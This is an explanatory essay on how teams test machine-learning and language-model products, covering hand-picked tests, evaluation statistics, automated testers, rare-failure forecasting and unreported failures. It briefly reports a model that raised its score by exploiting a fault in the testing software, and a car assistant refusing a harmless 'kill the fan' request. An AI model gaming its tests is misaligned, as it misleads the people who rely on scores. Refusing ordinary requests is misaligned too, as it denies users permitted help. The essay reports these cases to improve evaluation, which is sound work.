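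A lack of money can't be the whole explanation, because the listed company, which had the most advanced practices of the 17, used hand-picked cases too. The large companies in the Berkeley interviews also had more bugs than they could process. Companies with bigger budgets add other kinds of testing but don't seem to give up informal testing.

Waiting for complaints also looks cheaper when somebody else pays for the mistakes. An executive at a healthcare startup considered undetected failures "low risk" because they would lead to a $300 procedure instead of a $50 to $60 one. Hopkins and Booth note that the person receiving the procedure might not consider that low risk.

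### Tools that people misread

Software for inspecting models should reduce the need to try inputs one at a time. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 people at a large technology company use one of two popular tools for this. Both tools chart how much each feature, such as a person's age, raises or lowers a model's prediction. The model used 1994 US census records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, and the researchers set up the task to include six common problems.

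For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average, as a team might do to fill in missing values. The chart then showed a spike at 38. Four of the 11 were suspicious of it. One of the others said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

The participants noticed about 2.5 of the six problems on average, although the researchers asked a question that pointed towards each one and gave credit for any sign of doubt. Most of the successes came on two questions that required little chart reading. Ten people doubted that a model built on 1994 data would work well today, and eight saw that 20 mistakes were too few to show how to improve the model. The other four problems were faults in the data itself, and the participants found these 11 times out of a possible 44. They still rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

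The researchers then surveyed 197 people with the same data and tools. Some saw charts on which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared to matter most. These people had less confidence in the model than those who saw the real charts, but rated it about as ready to deploy. Overall, about two thirds rated its readiness above neutral. Fewer than 6% could accurately explain the scores on any of the charts. People with more machine learning experience read the charts better and were more reluctant to deploy the model.

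An engineer at the message company could make the same mistake. A chart might show her that "tarjeta", the Spanish word for card, makes the model more likely to label a message not urgent. She could recognise this as a fault, or she could decide it makes sense because most people who write about cards are asking about fees.

Misreading a chart doesn't explain why someone would type in test messages instead of using a tool, since most of these participants trusted the tools too much and only two of the 11 lost patience with them. The study does help explain why people can check a model with good software and still miss problems that later reach users. It may exaggerate how often that happens, because most of the 11 participants barely knew the census data and the people in the survey couldn't explore it themselves. A data scientist at work usually knows what a normal age column looks like.

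### Answers that nobody can specify in advance

Suppose the message company adds a language model that drafts replies. The sorter has only two possible outputs, so a stored test just needs to include the correct one. But a good reply to the stolen-card message could take thousands of forms, and a test that requires one exact sentence would reject nearly all of them. Anthropic lists grading by a second language model and grading by people as alternatives. The model's grades vary from one run to the next and people have to check them, while human grading is slow and expensive.

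The replies also vary between runs. A model that handles a certain request properly 75% of the time will pass three runs in a row only 42% of the time, so a failed test may not mean that anyone broke anything. Difficulty with testing also makes product decisions harder. *We Need Better Evals for LLM Applications*, a letter from the online-course company DeepLearning.AI, gives the example of a system in which one agent does research and another writes it up. To know whether adding a third agent to check facts would improve the results, the developers need an efficient way to grade them.

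Writing the criteria is hard because people change their minds about what a good reply needs as they read more of them. The company might start with three rules for a reply about a stolen card: it must be polite, confirm that the card is blocked and give a phone number. After grading 30 replies, an agent notices that several promise a refund, which the bank may refuse. None of the rules forbids this, so she adds a fourth and has to regrade all 30.

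Shankar, who also led the interviews with the 18 engineers, called this "criteria drift" in a 2024 paper, *Who Validates the Validators?* A speaker profile, *Shreya Shankar*, summarises the finding that people change their definition of a good output as they review more outputs, so a list of criteria written entirely in advance is bound to be incomplete.

The best reason for starting informally is that somebody has to read many outputs before the team can know what to test for, and a "vibe check" is one way to do that. According to the profile, the reading can stop once new outputs no longer reveal new kinds of failure, but a person who tries five prompts and likes the answers has stopped long before then.

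Anthropic recommends writing tests early because the team then has to decide what success means, while a team that waits has to infer it from a product already in use. This advice is compatible with criteria drift only if the team expects to rewrite the tests.

### Do teams that build coding agents need formal tests?

Coding agents, which write and run programs on a user's instructions, have been the main test of how far informal checking can go. The dispute in 2025 and 2026 was over evals, which are stored tasks with a fixed way of grading the results. In *Frequently Asked Questions (And Answers) About AI Evals* (2025), the software developer Simon Willison called a robust approach to evals the most important difference between reliable AI systems and "YOLO cross-fingers and hope it works development". His post recommends advice by Hamel Husain, who teaches a paid course on evals with Shankar.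 Husain regards evaluation as part of development, like debugging, and reports that it took 60% to 80% of development time on projects he had worked on. A startup with two engineers might reasonably put off evaluation if it takes that much time.

Both sides can cite the history of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Its developers began without evals and made quick changes based on feedback from Anthropic employees and outside users. They later added evals for narrow behaviors, such as concision and file editing, and then for harder ones, such as writing more elaborate code than a task needs. Anthropic accepts that teams can get "surprisingly far" with manual testing, dogfooding and intuition. It says trouble usually starts once the product has grown, when users report that the agent feels worse after a change and the team can't tell whether they are right.

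Claude Code's early success is weak evidence that other teams can do without formal tests, because its developers built on a model that their own company had trained and tested for programming. A team that uses a bought model to summarise medical notes gets much less help from tests others have already run.

Most of the people recommending evals have something to sell. Husain and Shankar sell a course, and Anthropic wants customers to move quickly to its new models, which is easier for teams with evals. *Evals for AI Agents* (2026), an announcement for an Anthropic event, claims that most teams releasing agents can't tell whether a new model improves their product, but it gives no figures. The claim may well be true, but it is weak evidence.

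Formal tests can mislead as well. Arize, which sells evaluation software, describes an example in *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust*. Buleandra, an Anthropic employee, measured a large improvement in a newer model. Before reporting it, he read the records of what the model had done and found that it had started limiting the number of rows its database queries returned, which happened to avoid a fault in the testing software. After he fixed the fault, much of the improvement disappeared. He needed both the score and the records to discover the problem.

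The argument for dogfooding is that it works when developers are typical users and errors are visible. A programmer who uses a coding agent all day meets both conditions better than almost anyone. She knows what she asked for, and if the program crashes, she sees it at once. Early on, when one change can make the agent obviously better or worse, using it herself may be all the testing she needs.

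But some serious errors in code don't show up in normal use. In one of Anthropic's sample tasks, an agent has to fix a login page that accepts empty passwords. A developer who always types her password could use that page for a year without noticing. Developers are also typical of only some users, and even Claude Code's team listened to people outside the company.

Meeting both conditions doesn't help much in comparing two versions either. A programmer who gives the agent 20 tasks a day will see about two failures a day if it succeeds 90% of the time and about three if it succeeds 85%. She is unlikely to notice the difference in a week, but over a million tasks it would mean 50,000 extra failures.

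The engineer who built the message sorter meets neither condition. She doesn't write to her own company in Spanish about a stolen card, and if she did, the sorter would mistakenly send her message to a queue she never opens.

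## What can a set of hand-picked tests show?

The engineer could have found the Spanish problem in a few minutes. Before release she typed in one line of Spanish, and the sorter got it right. If she had tried six messages like the ones Spanish-speaking customers send, the chance of the sorter getting all six right would have been 0.6 to the power of 6, or about 5%. Hand-picked tests can find a failure very efficiently if the tester suspects the right thing.

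One wrong output is enough to show that a failure exists, however the tester chose the input. But it doesn't show that the model can't do the task. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) points out that a language model will often fail at a task and then do it correctly once someone rewords the request. In a product with several parts, a failure also may not show which part to fix. Van der Maden and colleagues describe practitioners who had collected plenty of evaluation results but couldn't tell whether the fault lay in the prompt, the document search or the model.

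Hand-picked tests don't reliably measure how often a failure happens, because the result depends mostly on which tests the engineer chose. The sorter got one of her five messages wrong, the sarcastic one, which gives a failure rate of 20%, about 11 times the true rate of 1.78%. If she hadn't thought of sarcasm, the measured rate would have been 0%.

### How much do 50 clean tests prove?

Random testing is the best case. Suppose the engineer draws messages at random from live traffic, an agent labels them, and the sorter gets every one right. If the sorter's failure rate is p, each test comes out clean with probability 1 − p, and n tests all come out clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, we set that probability to 5% and solve for p:

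p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 50 tests this gives 5.8%. If the true rate were any higher, 50 clean tests would happen less than one time in 20, so 5.8% is the upper limit at 95% confidence. The limit falls slowly as the number of tests grows:

| Random tests, all clean | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Errors per day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 58,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 9,900 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
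| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

The real sorter makes 17,800 errors a day, yet it would pass 50 random tests without a mistake 41% of the time. Lowering the limit on the failure rate to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without a failure, or 500 hours of labelling at a minute each. A model that fails at exactly that rate would pass all 30,000 only 5% of the time. To have a good chance of passing, a model would need a failure rate several times lower.

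The limit is close to 3 divided by the number of tests. Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it for side effects that never appeared in a drug trial. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods, it also works for a subgroup, such as an age group, if you divide by the number of patients in that subgroup. The same is true for slices of a model's traffic. If a model handled 10,000 random messages correctly, and about 200 of them were in Spanish, the limit would be 0.03% for all traffic but about 1.5% for Spanish traffic.

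A clean result can also mean that nobody noticed the failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial that reports no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they studied, and for how long. If the person judging the sorter's outputs notices only 70% of the wrong ones, the true failure rate after 50 clean tests could be as high as 8.3%, rather than 5.8%. Software judges can miss failures too. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions recent work by Feng and colleagues on correcting for an imperfect AI judge when certifying that a failure rate is below some tolerance.

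Random tests are also poor at finding failures in a small slice. Spanish messages make up 2% of traffic and the sorter gets 40% of them wrong, so these errors are 0.8% of all traffic. A random sample of 100 messages has a 45% chance of containing none of them (0.992^100 ≈ 0.45). For a 95% chance of catching at least one, the engineer would need about 370 random messages, but only six if she tested only Spanish ones. She can only target a slice that somebody already suspects, which is one reason researchers have built software to search for failing slices automatically.

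### Telling 90% from 85%

The programmer who gives her coding agent 20 tasks a day was unlikely to notice in a week whether it succeeded 90% or 85% of the time. The number of tasks she would need on each version follows from a standard formula:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15) / 0.05² ≈ 680

Choosing 1.96 gives her at most a 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none, and choosing 0.84 gives her an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The middle part measures how much single pass-or-fail results vary. She divides by the square of the gap, so detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as many tests. At 20 tasks a day, she would need 34 working days to test each version.

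She would need fewer tasks if she gave both versions the same ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this because some tasks are hard for any model, and comparing results task by task removes that shared variation. If the two versions' results have a correlation of 0.5, about 350 shared tasks would be enough. In an example with made-up but plausible numbers, Miller calculates that detecting a gap of three percentage points takes 969 questions. He suggests that new test sets should contain at least 1,000.

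Even published comparisons often don't account for this. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for such calculations, notes that a two-point gap between models on a few thousand questions is often noise. In one public ranking it reanalysed, a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant.

A small test set can mislead even when it produces a significant result. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) explains that differences that reach significance in small samples tend to exaggerate the true ones. With 50 separate tests on each version, a gap would have to be about 13 points to be significant. If the true gap is five points, any significant result in the right direction will be more than double the true gap.

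### What the engineer loses by choosing

These calculations require tests drawn at random from the inputs the model will receive, but the engineer writes only the tests she can think of. If she writes 50 messages in English, she learns nothing about how the model handles Spanish, and another 500 in English wouldn't help.

Her messages will also resemble one another. If she writes ten versions of the stolen-card message, the sorter may well get all ten right for the same reason, and she will learn little more than she would from one. Miller found a similar effect in a reading test called DROP, which has several questions about each passage. Once he allowed for the shared passages, the margin of error was three times as large as the usual calculation gave, which is what we would expect from about a ninth as many independent questions.

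A data scientist testing by hand will also stop when she is satisfied. If a model fails 10% of the time and she decides in advance to run 20 random tests, all 20 will pass only 12% of the time. If she instead keeps testing until 20 in a row pass, she will eventually get them, after about 72 tests and seven failures on average. Counting those failures would give her a fair estimate of the failure rate, but in ad hoc testing nobody keeps that count, and it is easy to dismiss each failure as a silly input or something already fixed.

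Old failures are also a problem, because the team has trained the model to handle messages like them. When the retrained sorter gets the sarcastic message right, the team learns that the repair has held, but the message no longer counts towards the limit in the table. If the sorter passes 50 tests, of which 30 are old failures and 20 are random, the limit is 14% instead of 5.8%.

Testers pick hard cases on purpose, and passing 50 of those would be stronger evidence than passing 50 ordinary ones if the same cases were hard for people and for the model. But a plain message in Spanish about a stolen card is easy for a Spanish-speaking agent and often hard for the sorter. To check that her tests are harder than normal traffic, the engineer would have to measure how the sorter does on normal traffic.

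The choice of tests can determine which of two models looks better. Itzhak and colleagues took 100 problems from each of two programming benchmarks and had a language model rewrite them to suit different kinds of user. Another language model judged the answers from that user's point of view. In one pairing judged for a beginner, one model won 3% of the comparisons on the original prompts and 77% on the tailored ones. It won 6% when the prompts were rewritten but not tailored to anyone. A beginner choosing a model for herself might be right to trust the tailored version, but a company with a million customers has less reason to trust prompts that suit one of its engineers.

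### When the same test passes and then fails

The sorter normally gives the same output for the same message, but the language model's draft replies vary between runs, so one reply without errors may be luck.

Smaller models' results vary a lot when a test is repeated. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked small models the same multiple-choice questions ten times each. The models typically answered only 50% to 80% of the questions consistently, while medium-sized models were much more consistent. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) found a similar gap between a weaker and a stronger model in diagnosing the causes of faults. The weaker model solved 32% to 36% of the cases in only one or two of three attempts, compared with 7% to 8% for the stronger one. One method using the weaker model scored 62%, 69% and 76% on three runs, while a rival scored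 between 66% and 71%, so a team that ran each method once could have found either one better.

Failures that come and go are often concentrated in particular tasks. *GardenBench* (2026) cites a finding by Mehta that an agent's success rate can fall from 60% on one run to 25% when it has to succeed on eight runs in a row. If the agent had the same 60% chance on every task, it would pass all eight runs on fewer than 2% of them. So it must have been reliable on some tasks and unreliable on others, and one run of each task can't show which are which.

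Rare failures take far more repeats to find. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put the same harmful requests to five models 10,000 times. Many more of the requests drew at least one harmful answer than a single try had suggested. The repeats also reversed the safety ranking of two of the models.

Miller advises against reducing this variation by lowering the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its outputs are. Doing so changes the behaviour under test, unless the product will run at the lower setting too. It also may not remove the variation, since *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that hardware effects can produce different answers even at a temperature of zero. Miller suggests asking each question several times and averaging the results, though this can't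 show that a consistent answer is correct. In one of his examples with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten cuts the smallest gap between two models that the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5.

### Giving the tester a list

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method for structuring hand-picked tests, and tested how much the structure improves them. The tester fills in a table in which each row is a capability, such as handling negation, typos or people's names. The columns are three kinds of test: simple examples with a known answer, changes to an input that should leave the output alone, and changes that should push the output in a known direction. Templates with blanks turn one test idea into hundreds of sentences.

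The engineer could use the table to test the sorter. Translating a stolen-card message into Spanish shouldn't change whether it is urgent, so if the output changes, she knows without waiting for a label that one of the outputs is wrong.

The researchers used CheckList to test services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon that classify text as positive or negative. On sentences such as "The food is not poor", Google's service failed 54.2% of the time, Amazon's 29.4% and Microsoft's 18.8%. When the negation came at the end of the sentence, all three failed more than 90% of the time. Two research models also failed simple negation tests, although they were right on 91.5% and 93.9% of the ordinary test sentences that contained a negation. The rates for the commercial services apply to their 2019 versions, and they don't show how often customers met a failure, because the researchers chose the sentences.

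Microsoft's team had already tested its service extensively, using its own set of negation examples, and had spent years making fixes prompted by customers. In a session of about five hours with the researchers, the team thought of roughly 30 tests and had time to run about 20. These revealed many bugs that the team hadn't known about, including some in capabilities it had already tested. The session had no comparison group, so five more hours of the team's usual testing might also have found new bugs.

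In a second experiment, eighteen people with experience of language software spent two hours, including instructions, testing a model that decides whether two questions mean the same thing. As a comparison, one group of six got no further help. Another group got the list of capabilities, and a third got the list and the templates.

| Average per person | No help | List of capabilities | List and templates |
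|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Examples per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the increase in bugs found came with the list. People who also had templates produced about 40 times as many examples but found, on average, less than one more bug per person. With six people in each group, that difference could easily be chance. The people with no help mostly tried typos, vocabulary and synonyms, and none of them tested negation or the order of events. They also searched harder than many teams do before a release, because the researchers had asked them to spend the whole session exploring different capabilities.

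The participants rated how serious the bugs they found were, which could have favoured the groups with the new method, but an outsider's ratings gave nearly the same totals. The experiment is good evidence that a list reminds people to try things they would otherwise forget. It can't show how many failures all three groups missed. Ribeiro and colleagues make a related point about their fairness tests, which is that a model that passes may still be unfair, but not enough to fail tests this simple.

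### Tests that a model helps to write

A language model can suggest inputs the tester wouldn't have thought of. *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023) described people using one language model to test another. When they suspected a failure, they asked the first model for examples of it. When they didn't know where to start, they looked through its suggestions for a surprising output and formed a hypothesis from it.

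More recent tools automate most of the search for failures. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) reports tests of a GPT-5-based assistant that controls functions in a car. When one generated request asked it to turn off a reading light, shut down the climate control and "kill the fan", the assistant refused to answer. The researchers think it interpreted "kill" as malicious. An engineer writing tests by hand might never include that request, even though many drivers would phrase it that way.

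*STELLAR* (2026), which describes another automated tester, reports that a specialist with seven years' experience considered the failure types it found realistic for the system under test and most of the failures severe. This is one person's judgment of one system. The share of generated tests that fail is no better an estimate of how often the system fails in live use than the engineer's one in five, because the software looks for inputs that cause failures.

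AI tools that help testers also make mistakes. In *Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models* (2025), people found more visual defects in games with AI help, but their accuracy dropped when the AI described a scene wrongly. Giving them detailed information about the defects reduced some of that harm, but the information made no significant difference without AI help.

Automated testers can also give different results from one run to the next. *ARIA* (2026) ran a language model five times on each of six scenarios for testing a car's entertainment system, and all five runs had the same outcome in only three scenarios. Most of the variation came from runs that stopped with an error. Within each scenario, the runs that reached a verdict agreed, so a team could fix much of the problem by rerunning those that hit an error.

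Models write tests well when somebody has already defined the right answer precisely. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* asked GPT-5 to write tests for 43 software requirements, and it succeeded close to 96% of the time in each of three runs. The message company has no comparable definition of "urgent". A model could write 1,000 Spanish messages for the engineer in a few minutes, but an agent would still have to decide which were urgent.

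### From 1,000 tests to a million messages

The zero-failure limit counts each test only as a pass or a fail, so 1,000 clean tests can't rule out 3,000 failures a day. A language model provides more information than a pass or a fail. Each input has its own probability of producing a bad output, so some clean tests may have come much closer to failing than others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these near misses to forecast failures.

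An input's elicitation probability is the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. At the message company, this could be the chance that the model's reply to a certain message promises a refund the bank may refuse. The method ranks the test inputs by this probability and measures how quickly it rises among the riskiest ones.

Suppose that in a random test set of 1,000 messages, the riskiest one in 100 has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the riskiest one in 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 1,000. As powers of ten, those are 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, so making the message ten times rarer has reduced the exponent from 4 to 3, or by a quarter. The forecast is that each further tenfold step will reduce it by another quarter:

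| Riskiest message in | Exponent | Chance of a bad reply |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 3 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.25 | 1 in 178 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.69 | 1 in 49 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1.27 | 1 in 18 |

The model may never have promised a refund during testing, but the riskiest message in a normal day's traffic would have about a 5% chance of getting it to promise one.

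The full method uses the ten riskiest inputs instead of two points. It turns each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), plots the scores against the logarithm of how rare such an input is, and extends a straight line through them. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample, gives a reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, those values follow one of three patterns, one of which, the Gumbel distribution, gives a straight line on this scale.

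The same forecasts give the chance of at least one bad reply in a day. If message i has probability pᵢ of getting a bad reply, that chance is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), which is the earlier formula with a different p for each message. If a model sends a million replies a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being bad, there would be at least one bad reply on 63% of days.

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested the method on Anthropic's models. They generated 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, used 100 to 1,000 of these to forecast the results for 10,000 to 90,000, and compared the forecasts with the actual results. The forecast for the riskiest request was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all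 the requests. Low forecasts are dangerous because they make a model look safer than it is.

The average error was still 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the rest must have been off by more than a factor of 1,000 on average. The probabilities were mostly tiny, so in absolute terms the average errors stayed below 0.02. A team can use a forecast like this to see that a failure is likely to appear after release, but only as a rough guide to how often.

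Measuring the probabilities takes the most computation, since a reply that goes wrong once in 10,000 attempts may take tens of thousands of attempts to measure. In most of their experiments, the researchers avoided this by choosing one harmful sentence or keyword and calculating its probability directly from the model. This is quick, but it misses replies that give the same information in other words. In a smaller experiment, they sampled whole answers from a model, and the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the riskiest request would succeed in more than half of its attempts. Angell and colleagues have since found a way to measure the probabilities for whole answers with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain repetition. They sample from a version of the model altered to misbehave more often, then correct for the alteration.

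The forecasts also depend on users sending the same mix of inputs as the test set contained. Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens when the mix changes or when attackers adapt to the model, and their deployments were at most about 1,000 times larger than their test sets. Forecasting from 1,000 messages to a million a day already reaches that limit, and it would work only if the 1,000 came from real traffic. If the engineer wrote them herself, she would be forecasting the riskiest of a million messages that she might write, and hardly any of those would be in Spanish.

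## Which failures do users report, and which go unreported?

Customers send 20,000 Spanish messages a day of the kind the engineer never thought to write. In the three weeks before she heard about the stolen card, the sorter got about 168,000 of them wrong, and one complaint reached her. Most of the affected customers probably never complained, and some who did may have reached a support agent who apologised and closed the case.

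### From 10,000 errors to 15 usable reports

Five things have to happen before a failure becomes a report that an engineer can use. The user has to notice that something went wrong, blame the model, and bother to report it. Support then has to pass the report on, and the engineer has to be able to reproduce the failure.

The customer with the stolen card noticed a problem but had no reason to blame a model. She never saw the label "not urgent". She only knew that she had received no reply for three days, which a staff shortage could also have explained. If she had written in Spanish to complain about the delay, the sorter would have processed that message too, and it might have waited another three days.

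Now suppose the company's language model sends its replies without anyone checking them, and 10,000 of its million replies a day contain an error. The percentages below are assumptions, chosen only to show how the steps combine:

| Step | Assumed share | Number left per day |
|---|---|---|
| The model makes an error | | 10,000 |
| The customer notices | 30% | 3,000 |
| She blames the automatic reply | 10% | 300 |
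| She reports it | 20% | 60 |
| Support passes the report on | 50% | 30 |
| An engineer can reproduce the failure | 50% | 15 |

On these assumptions, 2% of the 3,000 customers who notice an error report it, so the company gets 60 reports a day. With a feedback button beside each reply, more of those customers might report errors, but the 7,000 errors that nobody noticed would still go unreported.

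The last step is harder with a language model than with the sorter, because the model's replies vary between runs. If the model makes a certain mistake in one run out of ten, an engineer who tries the customer's message five times has a 59% chance of never seeing it. She might then close the report as a misunderstanding.

### Sixteen reports about names and two about deadlines

Errors also differ in how easy they are to notice. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 bad replies greet the customer by the wrong name, and that 80% of those customers notice. Another 5,000 give too late a deadline for disputing a card payment. Only 2% of customers notice that, because the others have no reason to check. If 2% of the people who notice any error report it, the company receives these reports:

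| Error | Per day | Noticed | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong name | 1,000 | 800 | 16 |
| Wrong deadline | 5,000 | 100 | 2 |
| Everything else | 4,000 | 2,100 | 42 |
| Total | 10,000 | 3,000 | 60 |

An engineer who starts with the most common complaint will fix the names before the deadlines, even though wrong deadlines happen five times as often and can cost a customer the money she was disputing. People who notice a wrong deadline are probably more likely to report it than those who notice a wrong name, but they would have to be eight times as likely just to make the number of complaints equal. For the complaints to reflect how common each error is, 80% of the people who notice a wrong deadline would have to report it.

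Something similar may be happening with medical devices. In the United States, manufacturers must report certain deaths, injuries and malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 of these reports, filed between 2010 and 2023 for devices that use machine learning.

A blood glucose meter had 275 reports, many of them about mistakes by the user, such as using an expired test strip. A system that lets hospital staff follow patients' heart monitors remotely had two reports, both of failures to send emergency alerts to the right people. Neither failure seriously harmed a patient, but a similar failure could.

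These numbers don't show which device is more dangerous. The database doesn't record how often anyone uses a device, so the 275 reports could come from ten thousand readings or from many millions. A manufacturer with many reports may also just be more careful about filing them.

Two products accounted for 594 of the reports, or 63%. Babic and colleagues attribute more than 98% to fewer than five devices, but that is hard to reconcile with their own breakdown by product type, in which the four largest types make up 82%.

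The database's categories don't help much to identify the serious cases. Manufacturers had filed 91% of the reports as malfunctions, a label that covers both the expired strip and the failed alerts. They had filed two as deaths, but neither family's account suggested that the device was the cause. Someone has to read the reports to find the serious ones, and many contain too little information to be much use. None of the reports gave the location of the event, 32% gave no date, and 73% didn't indicate whether the person reporting was a health professional.

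Manufacturers tried to get more information. The maker of the glucose meter noted that one user refused to help its staff investigate and that another never answered. The message company can get information more easily because it can store the original message, the reply and the model version with every complaint.

### How many failures does nobody report?

Researchers have measured how often drug side effects go unreported by comparing official reports with the side effects detected through monitoring in hospitals and general practices. In a 2006 review, Hazell and Shakir gathered 37 such studies from 12 countries. *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms* reports that, across the review's 43 estimates, a median of 94% of detected side effects went unreported, with the middle half of the estimates ranging from 82% to 98%. In studies of a specific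 serious reaction to a specific drug, the median was 85%.

The 94% is the median estimate of under-reporting, as *Why are there deadly drugs?* also states, so about half of the estimates were higher. Other writers sometimes misstate it. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes under-reporting as "as high as 94%", which makes the figure sound like the worst case.

These studies come closest to measuring how often people report a failure they have noticed, because somebody had already detected the side effects. The middle half of the estimates corresponds to reporting rates of 2% to 18%, so the 2% assumed for the message company is at the low end of that range. At 18%, the 3,000 errors that customers notice would produce 540 reports a day instead of 60.

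But the comparison is loose. Doctors and nurses can report side effects as part of their jobs, while a customer who gets a bad reply can just ask again. On the other hand, a doctor may not realise that a symptom comes from a drug, so some of the 94% may have gone unreported because nobody recognised them as side effects.

Even very serious harm often goes unreported. Toxic epidermal necrolysis is a life-threatening skin reaction, usually to a drug. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a study that counted 674 cases in Canada over six years. Only 4% of them had reached the national reporting programme. Staff at one Australian centre, by contrast, had reported 71.6% of 81 cases of severe skin reactions to drugs.

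These rates differ too much for any standard multiplier to convert a number of reports into a number of failures. A hundred reports would mean about 140 cases at the Australian rate and 2,500 at the Canadian one.

The message company can estimate what share of errors its customers report by checking some replies itself. Suppose agents read 2,000 randomly chosen replies and find 20 with errors. That suggests about 10,000 errors a day, with a plausible range of roughly 6,000 to 15,000. If customers send 60 reports on a typical day, they are reporting between 0.4% and 1% of the errors. This is an average over all kinds of error, and the rate for wrong deadlines could be far lower.

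### What 163 reports revealed about an eyeglass detector

A 2021 study by Cabrera and colleagues suggests that developers can still learn a lot about a model from a set of failure reports. The researchers used more than 160,000 pictures of celebrities to train a model to detect whether a person was wearing glasses, and it was right over 99% of the time. They then collected 163 reports by paying people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to look at three pictures the model had got wrong and describe why they thought it had failed.

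The researchers built a tool called Deblinder to make sense of the reports. It picks out phrases that recur in the reports and arranges them by meaning, so that "frames" appears near "rims", and "hat" near "helmet". A developer can click on a phrase to read the reports behind it and group those that seem to share a cause. She can then test her idea by running the model on more pictures of the same kind.

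Ten practitioners, eight of them doctoral students, tried the tool in sessions of up to an hour. Eight got their ideas from the arrangement of phrases, and two arrived with suspicions of their own. They proposed these causes:

| Suspected cause | Practitioners who proposed it |
|---|---|
| Thin, clear or missing rims | 7 |
| Dark or tinted lenses | 5 |
| Something covering the eyes | 4 |
| Poor image quality | 2 |
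| Face turned to the side | 2 |
| Eyebrows mistaken for frames | 1 |
| Shadow over the eyes | 1 |
| Oddly positioned glasses | 1 |

Seven people agreed on thin or clear rims, but they had all read the same 163 reports, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Like any complaints, the reports cover only errors, and the people who wrote them may be wrong about the cause. One of the ten practitioners didn't realise at first that the model had misclassified every picture in the tool.

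The researchers next tested whether the suspected causes could help improve the model. They found 673 new pictures online of people with clear glasses or with partly covered faces, some wearing glasses and some not, and added them to the training data. As a control, they trained another version with 644 ordinary new pictures of people with and without glasses. They trained a third version with 600 extra pictures from the original celebrity collection.

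They repeated this with training sets of different sizes and scored each model on how well it avoided both missing glasses and detecting glasses that weren't there. The version trained on the suspected failures did best at almost every size. The version with ordinary new pictures also consistently beat the one with extra celebrity pictures, so part of the improvement came from new pictures of any kind. The benefit shrank as the training set grew, as expected when about 600 pictures are added to 40,000 to 70,000 others.

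Because of the control, this is better evidence than the usual check of retraining a model and seeing whether its score goes up. It suggests that the reports had described kinds of picture the training data lacked. It doesn't show which of the suspected causes was real, since the researchers added pictures of clear glasses and covered faces together. They also didn't compare Deblinder with a developer looking through the failed pictures without reports, so we can't tell how much the written explanations helped.

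A bigger limitation for developers who rely on user complaints is that the people writing the reports didn't have to find the failures. The researchers used existing labels to pick out the model's mistakes, then paid people to explain them. Real users have to notice a failure and decide to report it, and most failures are likely to go unreported because of those steps. The study shows what developers can learn from the reports they receive, but not how many reports real users would send or which failures they would report.

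Cabrera and colleagues imagine the detector in use at passport control, where travellers have to take off their glasses for a photograph and can report mistakes at the kiosk. A traveller without glasses has a strong reason to report the mistake if the kiosk keeps prompting her to remove them. But if the model misses a traveller's clear-framed glasses, she will probably have her picture taken and walk on. Real travellers might therefore rarely report missed clear-framed glasses, the failure that seven of the ten practitioners identified.

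The practitioners also thought failure reports would suit only systems whose inputs and outputs users understand, such as those that caption photographs. Few people could spot a mistake by a model that processes financial data or raw signals. In specialised fields, the reports could come from experts, such as radiologists who see a model's reading of an X-ray.

### Answers that people like too much

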